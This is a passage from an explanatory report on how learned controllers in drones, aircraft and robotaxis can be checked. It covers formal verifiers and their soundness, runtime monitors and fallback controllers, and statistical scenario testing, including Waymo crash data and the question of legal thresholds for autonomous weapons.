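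Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always choose a limit large enough to contain every error the system will meet, but nobody knows in advance how large that limit must be, and the taxiing proof already fails at 99.7%. The errors also came from simulated pictures. A wet runway or a low sun may produce larger errors, and only tests in those conditions can show how often. The safety claim then depends on a measured frequency, as it does under the violation-rate definition.

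This approach doesn't extend to recognising civilians. An estimate of distance can be wrong by half a metre and do no harm, so a limit on its error can be above zero and still prevent disaster. But when a system has to tell a bus from a fuel tank, its answer is either right or wrong. The only limit that would protect the bus is one that allows no mistakes, which is what the engineer needed to prove in the first place.

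### Mistakes in the verifier

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because computers round numbers. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network. A verifier that rounds its own calculations may also accept a bound that is slightly wrong.

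In 2017, Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have made their program at least ten times slower. They regularly checked how much error had built up, but wrote that these checks increased confidence without guaranteeing soundness. Some newer tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers report that the tool, which came third in the 2026 competition, produces bounds that remain sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem by running the network on every rounded input instead of reasoning about its layers.

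Ordinary programming mistakes in a verifier also matter, and they are hard to detect because a wrong report of "safe" looks the same as a correct one unless somebody finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addressed this by training networks to contain counterexamples that standard search methods miss. It exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

VNN-COMP now includes queries of this kind, as well as networks built from logic puzzles whose answers the organisers know in advance. A correct answer earns 10 points, an undecided one earns nothing and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than about 94% likely to be right. This penalty strongly deters guessing in a competition, but it would be too weak a deterrent if the tools were used to approve weapons.

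The table shows results for seven of the 13 tools. The penalties cover the competition's whole main track and include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts.

| Tool | ACAS Xu queries settled (of 186) | Hidden-counterexample queries settled (of 60) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 59 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 53 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 21 | 0 |
| CORA | 184 | 14 | 1 |
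| NeuralSAT | 183 | 27 | 94 |
| n2v | 118 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 11 | 14 |

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. A new tool called Agate received the most, 955, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The winner's only penalty came on the hidden-counterexample queries, which its developers had proposed. Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound a rover's learned controller, so an error in that program could also have undermined their proof.

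These counts may miss some errors. On the 200 image queries mentioned earlier, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have been right, but a tool usually loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the researchers who set these queries had already removed most of those with known counterexamples. ACT received ten penalties on other queries.

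Even checking a counterexample can be difficult. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then correctly prove a property while another earned points for "disproving" it. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran each network in one fixed software environment. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that under any rule of this kind, borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. A regulator could avoid most of these disputes by requiring a safety margin much larger than the rounding error.

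### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input. A "safe" verdict usually comes with nothing comparable, so the regulator has to trust the verifier, which is a large program. If the verifier also produced a proof certificate, which records the steps of its argument, a much smaller program could check them.

In the earlier example of the drone beside a wall, interval arithmetic failed on the starting range [1, 2] at the second step but succeeded on [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] separately. A certificate would list the two pieces and the bounds for each. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover the whole range, repeat a few additions and compare the results with the wall's position. This check wouldn't depend on how the verifier chose the split, so a bug in that choice could waste time but not produce a false proof.

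Katz and colleagues proposed externally checkable proofs in 2017, and several groups have since developed ways to produce them. Nine years later, Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal. The case for them has become stronger as verifiers have become easier to write. Over two months, two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write Vibecheck, the verifier that came second with no penalties. A regulator who had certificates would not need to decide whether to trust a program written that way. The certificates would still depend on the specification and the model of the physics being correct.

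### "Undecided" is not a property of the drone

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN splits a region of inputs whenever its bounds are too loose and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If it can neither prove nor disprove the property within the user's time limit, it returns "unknown".

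A correct proof or disproof is a fact about the network and the specification, while an "unknown" result also depends on the tool, the computer and the time limit. The ACAS Xu checks that ran out of time in 2017 are an example. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries on the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled fewer than half under the same limit.

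Even with more time, a verifier can leave some queries undecided. The researcher who proposed another set of VNN-COMP queries ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 1.3% of the images undecided for one classifier and 14.3% for another.

A maker can deliberately make a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. Researchers at George Mason University built a program, ReluSplitter, that rewrites networks in this way to create tougher test problems. On a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, the two leading tools settled all 120 queries, while PyRAT settled 78% and another tool 68%. The same tool can therefore reach a verdict on one network but not on another that behaves identically in every situation.

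This makes "undecided" a poor basis for legality. If the law treated it as "unsafe", a banned drone could become lawful just because a ministry bought a faster computer, while treating it as "safe" could let a maker gain approval by making the network harder to analyse. Specifying one tool, one computer and one time limit would make the verdict repeatable, but legality would then depend on that tool's weaknesses, as noted earlier.

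Certificates would work better, because the maker could search for a proof with any tool and for as long as it liked, and the regulator would only have to run the checker. Without a certificate, the assessor would record which tools had failed, on what computer and after how long, and would draw no conclusion about the drone from the failure alone. The drafters of the law would have to decide who must then supply other evidence.

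## Can a runtime monitor make an unverified controller acceptable?

A runtime monitor can make an unverified controller acceptable if the machine always has a safe fallback and the monitor can measure how close the machine is to losing it. Engineers can then prove that the machine stays within its limits whatever the controller commands, so they don't need to verify the controller itself. This works well for keeping an aircraft above a minimum height, but much less well for stopping a drone from mistaking a bus for a fuel tank, because the monitor would also have to recognise the bus.

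### Keeping a way out

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and its classic form is the Simplex architecture. The monitor checks the machine's state at regular intervals and must switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still prevent a violation.

The monitor may therefore leave the learned controller in charge only while

R(x, τ) ⊆ S.

Here x is the current state and τ is the time until the next check. R(x, τ) contains every state the machine could reach before that check, under any command the learned controller could issue and any permitted disturbance. S contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from then on. If the condition holds now, the machine will still be in S at the next check. At that point, either the condition holds again or the monitor hands control to the fallback controller, which can still keep the machine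 safe.

The only fact about the network that this argument uses is the range of commands it could issue. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when they change the main controller. The guarantee would still hold if a maker retrained the network every week or built one that no verifier could analyse.

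Engineers can calculate S in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every check to see whether it ends safely. The first method becomes impractical for complicated machines. The second scales better, but its forecasts become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. Simulation also lets engineers use an unverified fallback planner, because the monitor checks each plan the planner proposes. If the planner later fails to produce a safe plan, the machine follows the last one that passed.

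*ASTM F3269*, ASTM's standard for unmanned aircraft, adopts the Simplex approach. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the burden of verification falls on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback. The standard allows several fallbacks, such as one for the ground, one for other aircraft and one for no-fly zones, and its second version allows for other kinds of filter. Separate fallbacks can conflict, however. A drone about to hit the ground and cross a boundary might cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. Somebody has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, and for a boundary around a hospital that is partly a legal decision.

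### When does the car have to brake?

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. But a monitor set to switch to braking at 40 metres can switch too late, because the car may pass that point between two checks.

Let the monitor check every 0.1 seconds, and let the learned controller accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in between. In the worst case, the car covers 2.01 metres before the next check and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then needs 20.2² / 10 = 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the lorry is closer than about 42.8 metres. In general,

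d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b + e,

where v is the speed, a the greatest acceleration, b the braking and e the most by which the sensor may overstate the distance.

| Assumptions | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| Checks every 0.1 s, exact distance, dry road | 42.8 m |
| Distance reading may be wrong by 2 m | 44.8 m |
| Wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |
| Checks every 1 s | 69.4 m |

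If the engineers forget the 2-metre error, the car can hit the lorry at about 16 km/h. If the sensor errs the other way, a monitor set to 44.8 metres will start braking when the lorry is really 46.8 metres away. The car then stops sooner than it needs to, which is harmless here but would be a nuisance in traffic. Wrong assumptions about the road matter more, because a monitor set for dry asphalt would let the car hit the lorry at about 33 km/h in the wet.

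An inspector could check all these figures with a test track and a stopwatch. None of them requires any knowledge of the network.

### Correcting commands instead of taking over

A Simplex switch is abrupt. If it hands control back to the learned controller too soon, the car may alternate between accelerating and braking hard. Gentler designs leave the learned controller in charge but change which actions it may take.

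A shield removes forbidden actions and lets the controller choose among the rest. With the lorry 42.3 metres away and an exact sensor, the shield would block acceleration, which needs 42.8 metres, but allow a steady speed, which needs 42.0. Researchers also use shields while a network is learning by trial and error, so that it doesn't damage the machine.

A control barrier function turns the remaining safety margin into a single number and limits how fast that number may shrink. For the car, let h be the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance:

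h = d − v² / 2b

The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. For the car, this limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ b(αh / v − 1).

If α is 1 per second, the car travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the lorry is 68 metres away. At 60 metres it may not accelerate, at 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. If the controller's command is outside the limit, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one. The ride is smoother than with a switch, but the filter intervenes much earlier. A real filter would also need extra distance for sensor errors and the time between checks.

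### What has flown

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with a system of this kind, Auto GCAS, in 2014. It simulates a recovery manoeuvre, and if the simulated path comes too close to the terrain, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

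Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The engineers therefore measured when pilots themselves chose to pull up, and decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. Pilots can still turn it off, which is a difficulty for any legal test based on the monitor, because its guarantee covers only the flights on which it stays on.

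More recently, barrier functions have been tested on a full-sized aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024. The filter blends the pilot's commands with a level 180-degree turn, and gives the turn more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. The pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force, and the filter passed all 14 test points. But the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the model assumed. The law would have to state whether such an overshoot counts as a breach, or engineers would have to set the filter's limit slightly inside the legal one.

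Neither system supervised a neural network on these flights. A pilot trying to break the limits is still a fair test because the mathematics doesn't depend on who issues the commands, although a network could issue rapid sequences of commands that no pilot would. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the safety of a planned flight test in which a network would fly a wingman, an aircraft that keeps formation with a leader. The plan includes protections that a weapon in use would mostly lack: a human safety pilot ready to take over, scenarios planned in advance, fixed height limits and no adversary.

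### Can a monitor tell when the network is wrong?

The monitors described so far measure distance, speed and height. A network that interprets pictures needs a different kind of monitor, because no simple instrument measures whether an object is a bus. Many of these monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that networks fail most often on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain. The second flagged pictures whose brightness, saturation, detail or edges were unusual compared with the training pictures. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced when it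 was right. The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Network's errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar picture | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
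| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The first two monitors did little better than rejecting a fifth of the pictures at random. All three together caught nearly half the errors, but they also rejected so many correct answers that the answers they accepted were only slightly more reliable than the full set. Dario and colleagues conclude that rejecting so many usable pictures makes the system unfit for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors and a strict definition of error, so other designs may do better.

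The unfamiliar-picture monitor performed very differently when the researchers damaged the pictures. With mild electronic noise, it rejected nearly all the pictures, although the network was still right on 68% of them. With a moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the pictures, and the monitor caught only about one in six of these errors. Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as wrong answers, so a monitor trained to find one can easily miss the other.

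A monitor trained directly on a network's mistakes can do much better. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built one for a detector that looks for people in pictures. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with the output of a second, general-purpose vision network and rejects the picture if the two don't match. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures that the monitor accepted. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs raised the figure to no more than 65.5%.

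The detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted pictures. In rain, snow and fog the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The researchers had set the alarm threshold on ordinary photographs and left it unchanged, so the false-alarm rate in bad weather may not have been 5%.

Monitors of simple quantities have better-supported error rates. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes one that warns a pilot during a rudder manoeuvre if the sideways load is likely to pass a limit. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of missed warnings, and the method sets the alarm from recorded examples. After training on 50 unsafe runs, the monitor stayed below the chosen rate on 500 test runs. A regulator could write such a rate into a rule. However, the rate is an average over flights like those in the training data, so it is not guaranteed for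 a different aircraft or an unrecorded manoeuvre.

### Should the law test the envelope instead of the network?

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a controller's capability from its authority. The controller can output any command, but its commands reach the motors only while the monitor permits it. A legal threshold could likewise apply only to the monitor and the fallback, requiring them to keep the machine within a stated envelope of permitted places, speeds, heights and times.

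This would solve several problems that proofs about networks leave open. The maker could update the network without a new approval. The assessor would examine a small program and some measured quantities, and an "undecided" verdict on the network would no longer matter.

The approach can hide a bad network, though. If the learned controller keeps heading for the edge of the envelope, the fallback will take over repeatedly, and each takeover carries some risk. Suppose one emergency stop in 10,000 leads to a rear-end collision. A car that makes ten such stops a day would cause a collision about every three years without ever leaving its envelope. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. A rule could therefore require that the fallback works and also limit how often it may take over.

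The envelope test is most convincing for aircraft. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can climb, turn back or circle. Satellite navigation, altimeters and terrain maps give the monitor the data it needs without any neural network. Other aircraft make the problem harder, because circling is safe only if none of them is in the way. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) tests collision avoidance for groups of up to 15 aircraft. A plan counts as permanently safe only if it ends with every pair of aircraft moving apart for several seconds and all of them flying nearly level. The monitor then needs the position of every aircraft and must be able to command them all, or at least predict what the others will do.

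Stopping is an excellent fallback for a car on an empty road, but it may be the most dangerous thing the car can do in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. The set S has to exclude states from which the car can only stop in such a place, so the monitor needs a map and a way to get the car to the hard shoulder. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly guard against immediate dangers, such as collisions and leaving the road. A command can pass those checks and still commit the car to a route that it can't finish without entering a restricted area.

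The car's monitor must also detect whether the road is clear. If it uses the same camera and network as the learned controller, it will fail at the same moments. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 100, and a separate radar also misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If the monitor relies on the network's output instead, the rate stays at one in 100. The monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues falls between these two cases because it runs a second network on the same photograph, and fog hides a pedestrian from both networks.

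False alarms limit what such a monitor can do. At ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% would make the car brake unnecessarily every two seconds on average. Engineers could require three alarms in a row, but at 20 m/s the car would travel another four metres before braking. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes the underlying problem: switching logic that has to make decisions under uncertainty may need a learned component of its own. Approving the monitor then becomes at least as hard as approving the network it supervises.

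A weapon that can hold fire seems to have the best fallback of the three. A gun turret that holds fire harms nobody and needs no braking distance. If the monitor loses its satellite signal or the camera image looks abnormal, it can withhold permission to fire. Designers can make it much stricter than a car's monitor because a false alarm doesn't endanger traffic. But a ship's defensive gun that holds fire may let a missile through, and an attack drone is itself a moving bomb that still has to stop. If the fuel-depot drone dives at 30 m/s and can slow down at 10 m/s², it needs 45 metres to stop, so the monitor has to decide while the target is still small in the image.

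Some limits on the drone are well suited to a monitor, which can check that the drone stays within its four square kilometres, keeps 200 metres from the hospital and makes no attack after twenty minutes. An enemy who jams the satellite signal would only make the drone hold fire. An enemy who sends a false signal could do worse, by causing the monitor to calculate the wrong position. The proof assumes a bound on the position error, and that bound has to hold even when an enemy is trying to cause a larger error.

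These limits do not prevent the drone from attacking a bus inside the permitted area. To prevent that, the monitor has to identify the object, and it may do this no better than the runway monitors. Suppose the drone would pick the wrong object on two flights in 100, and its monitor matches the combined performance of the three runway monitors. The monitor would call off about 39 of the 100 attacks, including one of the two wrong ones. If the army does not replace the cancelled attacks, this halves the number of wrong strikes. If the army sends more drones until it has carried out 100 strikes, about 1.7 of them will hit the wrong object, only slightly fewer than the two expected without a monitor.

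A treaty could reasonably accept a proven envelope as evidence of where and when a weapon can strike. To judge what the weapon will strike within that envelope, a reviewer would still need a measured error rate for the network and monitor together.

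## How much can scenario-based testing establish?

Scenario-based testing can measure how often a machine fails, provided the tests resemble the situations the machine will meet. The main difficulty with a robotaxi is running enough tests, because the worst failures are very rare. A few hundred flights are enough to test whether an attack drone meets a limit such as one wrong strike in 100, but nobody can be sure that those flights resemble a battle.

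### From a sentence to a single run

Engineers first describe a situation in a sentence, called a functional scenario. They turn it into a logical scenario by naming the quantities that can vary and giving each a range. Choosing one value from each range produces a concrete scenario.

| Level | Example for the fuel-depot drone |
|---|---|
| Functional | A bus passes the depot in low sun while the drone makes its final approach |
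| Logical | Bus 5 to 50 m from the tank, moving at 0 to 15 m/s; sun 0 to 30 degrees above the horizon; wind 0 to 12 m/s; approach from any direction |
| Concrete | Bus 12 m from the tank, moving at 8 m/s; sun at 11 degrees; wind 4 m/s; approach from due west |

Engineers can run only the concrete version of a scenario. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) adds that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone states how the machine is expected to behave, so testers need a specification just as verifiers do. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a manufacturer that already works this way and derived logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system from a UN regulation.

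Ten values for each of the five quantities in the table give 100,000 concrete scenarios. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) notes that the number depends on how many quantities there are, how wide their ranges are and how finely testers divide them. Halving the gap between values for all five quantities multiplies the number of scenarios by about 32. But a continuous range contains infinitely many values, so the share of possible scenarios that testers have run is always zero.

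"Coverage" therefore has to mean something countable, such as the share of grid cells in which testers ran at least one scenario. Even when that share is 100%, a drone can fail in conditions between those tested. If testers try the sun at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 degrees, they will miss the failure of a drone that mistakes the bus for a tank only between 10 and 11 degrees, when glare hides the windows.

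A test result applies to similar, untested scenarios only if something limits how much the behaviour can change between them. Suppose each extra metre per second of wind can push the drone at most 5 metres further off its path. If the drone clears the hospital's boundary by 20 metres in a test, it would not cross that boundary in winds up to 4 m/s stronger. As noted earlier, no such limit can hold for a yes-or-no choice, and testers don't know where the drone's answer switches from tank to bus.

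Testing also covers only the quantities on the list. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies a mismatch between the operating domain as described in words and the same domain as expressed in parameters as a major source of insufficient specification. The phrase "streets with vehicles" includes a bus painted with a fuel company's advertisement, but none of the ranges in the table covers such a bus.

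### What a clean record proves

Testers can still estimate a failure rate by drawing situations at random from the distribution the machine will face. If the machine fails in a share p of those situations, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A machine with a higher failure rate than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. If the machine fails a few times, testers need more runs to support the same bound.

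| Bound on the failure rate | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The drone that picked the right object in 98 of 100 test flights would therefore need about 530 more flights without a failure to support an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. Its current record supports a bound of about 6.2%.

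Three million flights of twenty minutes add up to a million hours, or 114 years. A thousand simulators running at normal speed could finish them in six weeks. But the runs also have to be independent. If all three million take place in models of the same 50 streets, the sample size for a fault that depends on the street is only 50, and the bound is 3/50, or 6%.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

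Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported at the time, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety.

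Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has now driven nearly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to show a significant difference. The evidence is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

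In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), although they had to use Waymo's own mileage data. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

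None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence. Human drivers in those areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 times per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. The cyclist figures are also inconclusive, because Waymo's three crashes with cyclists are compatible with any rate from 62% below that of human drivers to nearly four times as high.

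The human rate is less certain than such comparisons suggest. Teoh and colleagues calculate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses a figure of 6.71. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and the two figures also cover different areas and years. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers on either figure, by 76% or 90%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also reports 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, a measure that doesn't depend on police reports. But a law that required a machine to be "safer than a human driver" would have to specify which human rate to use, since a machine could pass against one and fail against the other.

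Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crash types instead of crash rates, and could therefore include companies that publish no mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of crashes than they do among human drivers. Testers who take their scenarios only from human crashes may therefore focus on the wrong failures.

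Jang's study also shows that outside checkers face a problem because companies write the accounts of their own crashes. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read the companies' accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. For the rear-end result, Jang relied on the contact points instead.

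### Finding rare failures faster

Developers can find rare failures before launch by making them more common in simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose strong glare affects one flight in 1,000. The drone strikes the wrong object on a tenth of those flights and never otherwise, so its true failure rate is one in 10,000. Testers who simulate ordinary flights need about a million runs to see 100 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%.

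With a method called importance sampling, they need only 2,000. They add glare to half of the runs, and they count each failure as

w = (probability of glare in use) / (probability of glare in the test) = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

of a failure. About 100 of the 1,000 flights with glare fail, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001. This is the correct rate, from 500 times fewer runs.

The speed-up depends on knowing which conditions to make more common. Suppose the drone also fails on one ordinary flight in 10,000, for a reason unrelated to glare. Its true failure rate is twice as high, but the testers have a 90% chance of missing the second fault in the 1,000 runs without glare. If they do, they will report half the true rate and have no sign of the error.

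Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without testers having to guess the cause. A program controls the gusts, sensor noise and other traffic from moment to moment, and learns by trial and error which combinations make the machine fail. It earns a higher reward for likelier disturbances, which steers it towards plausible failures. Learned adversarial traffic is similar, using neural networks to drive the surrounding vehicles in ways that provoke mistakes. Manganaris and colleagues call searches for violations of the specification "falsification".

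The share of runs that fail in such a search depends on how good the search is, so it isn't the machine's failure rate. Suppose the program finds 100 ways to make the drone hit the bus, all in glare. If the drone fails on a tenth of flights with glare, and glare affects one flight in 1,000, the failure rate is one in 10,000. Where glare affects one flight in ten, the rate is one in 100. The search would produce the same 100 failures for both places. To calculate the failure rate from the search, testers must know how likely each disturbance was in the search and how likely it is in use. The search must also have some chance of trying every disturbance that could cause a failure.

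*TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator that estimates crash rates by generating whole streets of realistic traffic instead of replaying a list of cases. Its developers tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes over 936 hours of computing. They estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Such a high rate is easy to measure, but if computing time grew in proportion to the rarity of crashes, measuring a planner as safe as the average driver equally well would take more than 200 years on the same machines. Developers of safer systems therefore have a greater need for shortcuts such as importance sampling, and their estimates depend more on the weights.

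### Conformal prediction and its assumption

The 3/n rule applies to tests that a machine either passes or fails. Conformal prediction also works for quantities, such as how far the drone lands from its aim point. Testers fly it 99 times, sort the distances and take the 95th smallest, which might be 4.2 metres. If all 100 flights are interchangeable, the next one has at least a 95% chance of landing within 4.2 metres. It is equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth, and in the first 95 its distance is no greater than 4.2 metres.

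The method requires no knowledge of the network or of how its errors are distributed, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that the flights would be equally probable in any order. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) points out that data from a machine under feedback control often violates this assumption, because each command changes the situation that follows. An adaptive version relaxes the assumption but guarantees only a long-run average, which still permits a series of bad flights.

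Testers can avoid part of the problem by treating each flight as a single observation, but then a flight with 12,000 commands counts only once. The 95% is also an average over all flights, so the drone could miss by more than 4.2 metres on nearly every flight in one kind of street. Guaranteeing that failures are rare also takes as much data as before. 99 flights can support at most a 99% guarantee, and a guarantee of at most one failure in a million flights takes about a million flights.

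### Do simulated results hold on the road?

*TeraSim* gave Autoware's planner the true position of every object and colour of every traffic light, so its crash rate leaves out perception errors, which matter most for the drone. The rate would at least be easy to check, because a few thousand miles in similar traffic should produce several crashes if it is right. But regulators would have to take a simulated rate of one crash in 100 million miles largely on trust, because checking it the same way would take hundreds of millions of miles.

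Waymo's record allows a rough comparison between simulated and real driving. According to Waymo, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Road data show a similar pattern in less serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. So the simulation seems to have been right about which crashes the software avoids best, but this doesn't show that a simulated failure rate would be right even to within a factor of ten.

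Small errors in the physics also matter near a limit. A simulator built on the engineers' model of the F-16 would have missed the g-force overshoot described earlier.

### When the situations change

The main objection to these figures is that each holds only for the distribution of situations that the testers or the fleet sampled. A new city or an enemy can change the situations the machine faces, and a software update can change the machine.

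Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. So far, though, its record on surface streets has carried over fairly well from city to city. The table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Driverless cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
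| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The driverless rate varies across these cities by a factor of less than two, while the human rate varies by a factor of more than three. But none of the cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June because of construction zones, and *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller,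 2026) describes cars driving past closed ramps. In November it recalled all 4,488 vehicles, partly for entering closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). An excellent crash record on surface streets could not have revealed this fault, and entering a closed lane counts as a crash only if the car hits something.

An enemy can make the statistics more misleading than a new road can. In the earlier example, the drone's overall error rate was about 0.6% because most of its flights were over open road. An enemy who parks a bus beside every fuel depot raises that to 10%, the rate over streets with buses, without altering the drone.

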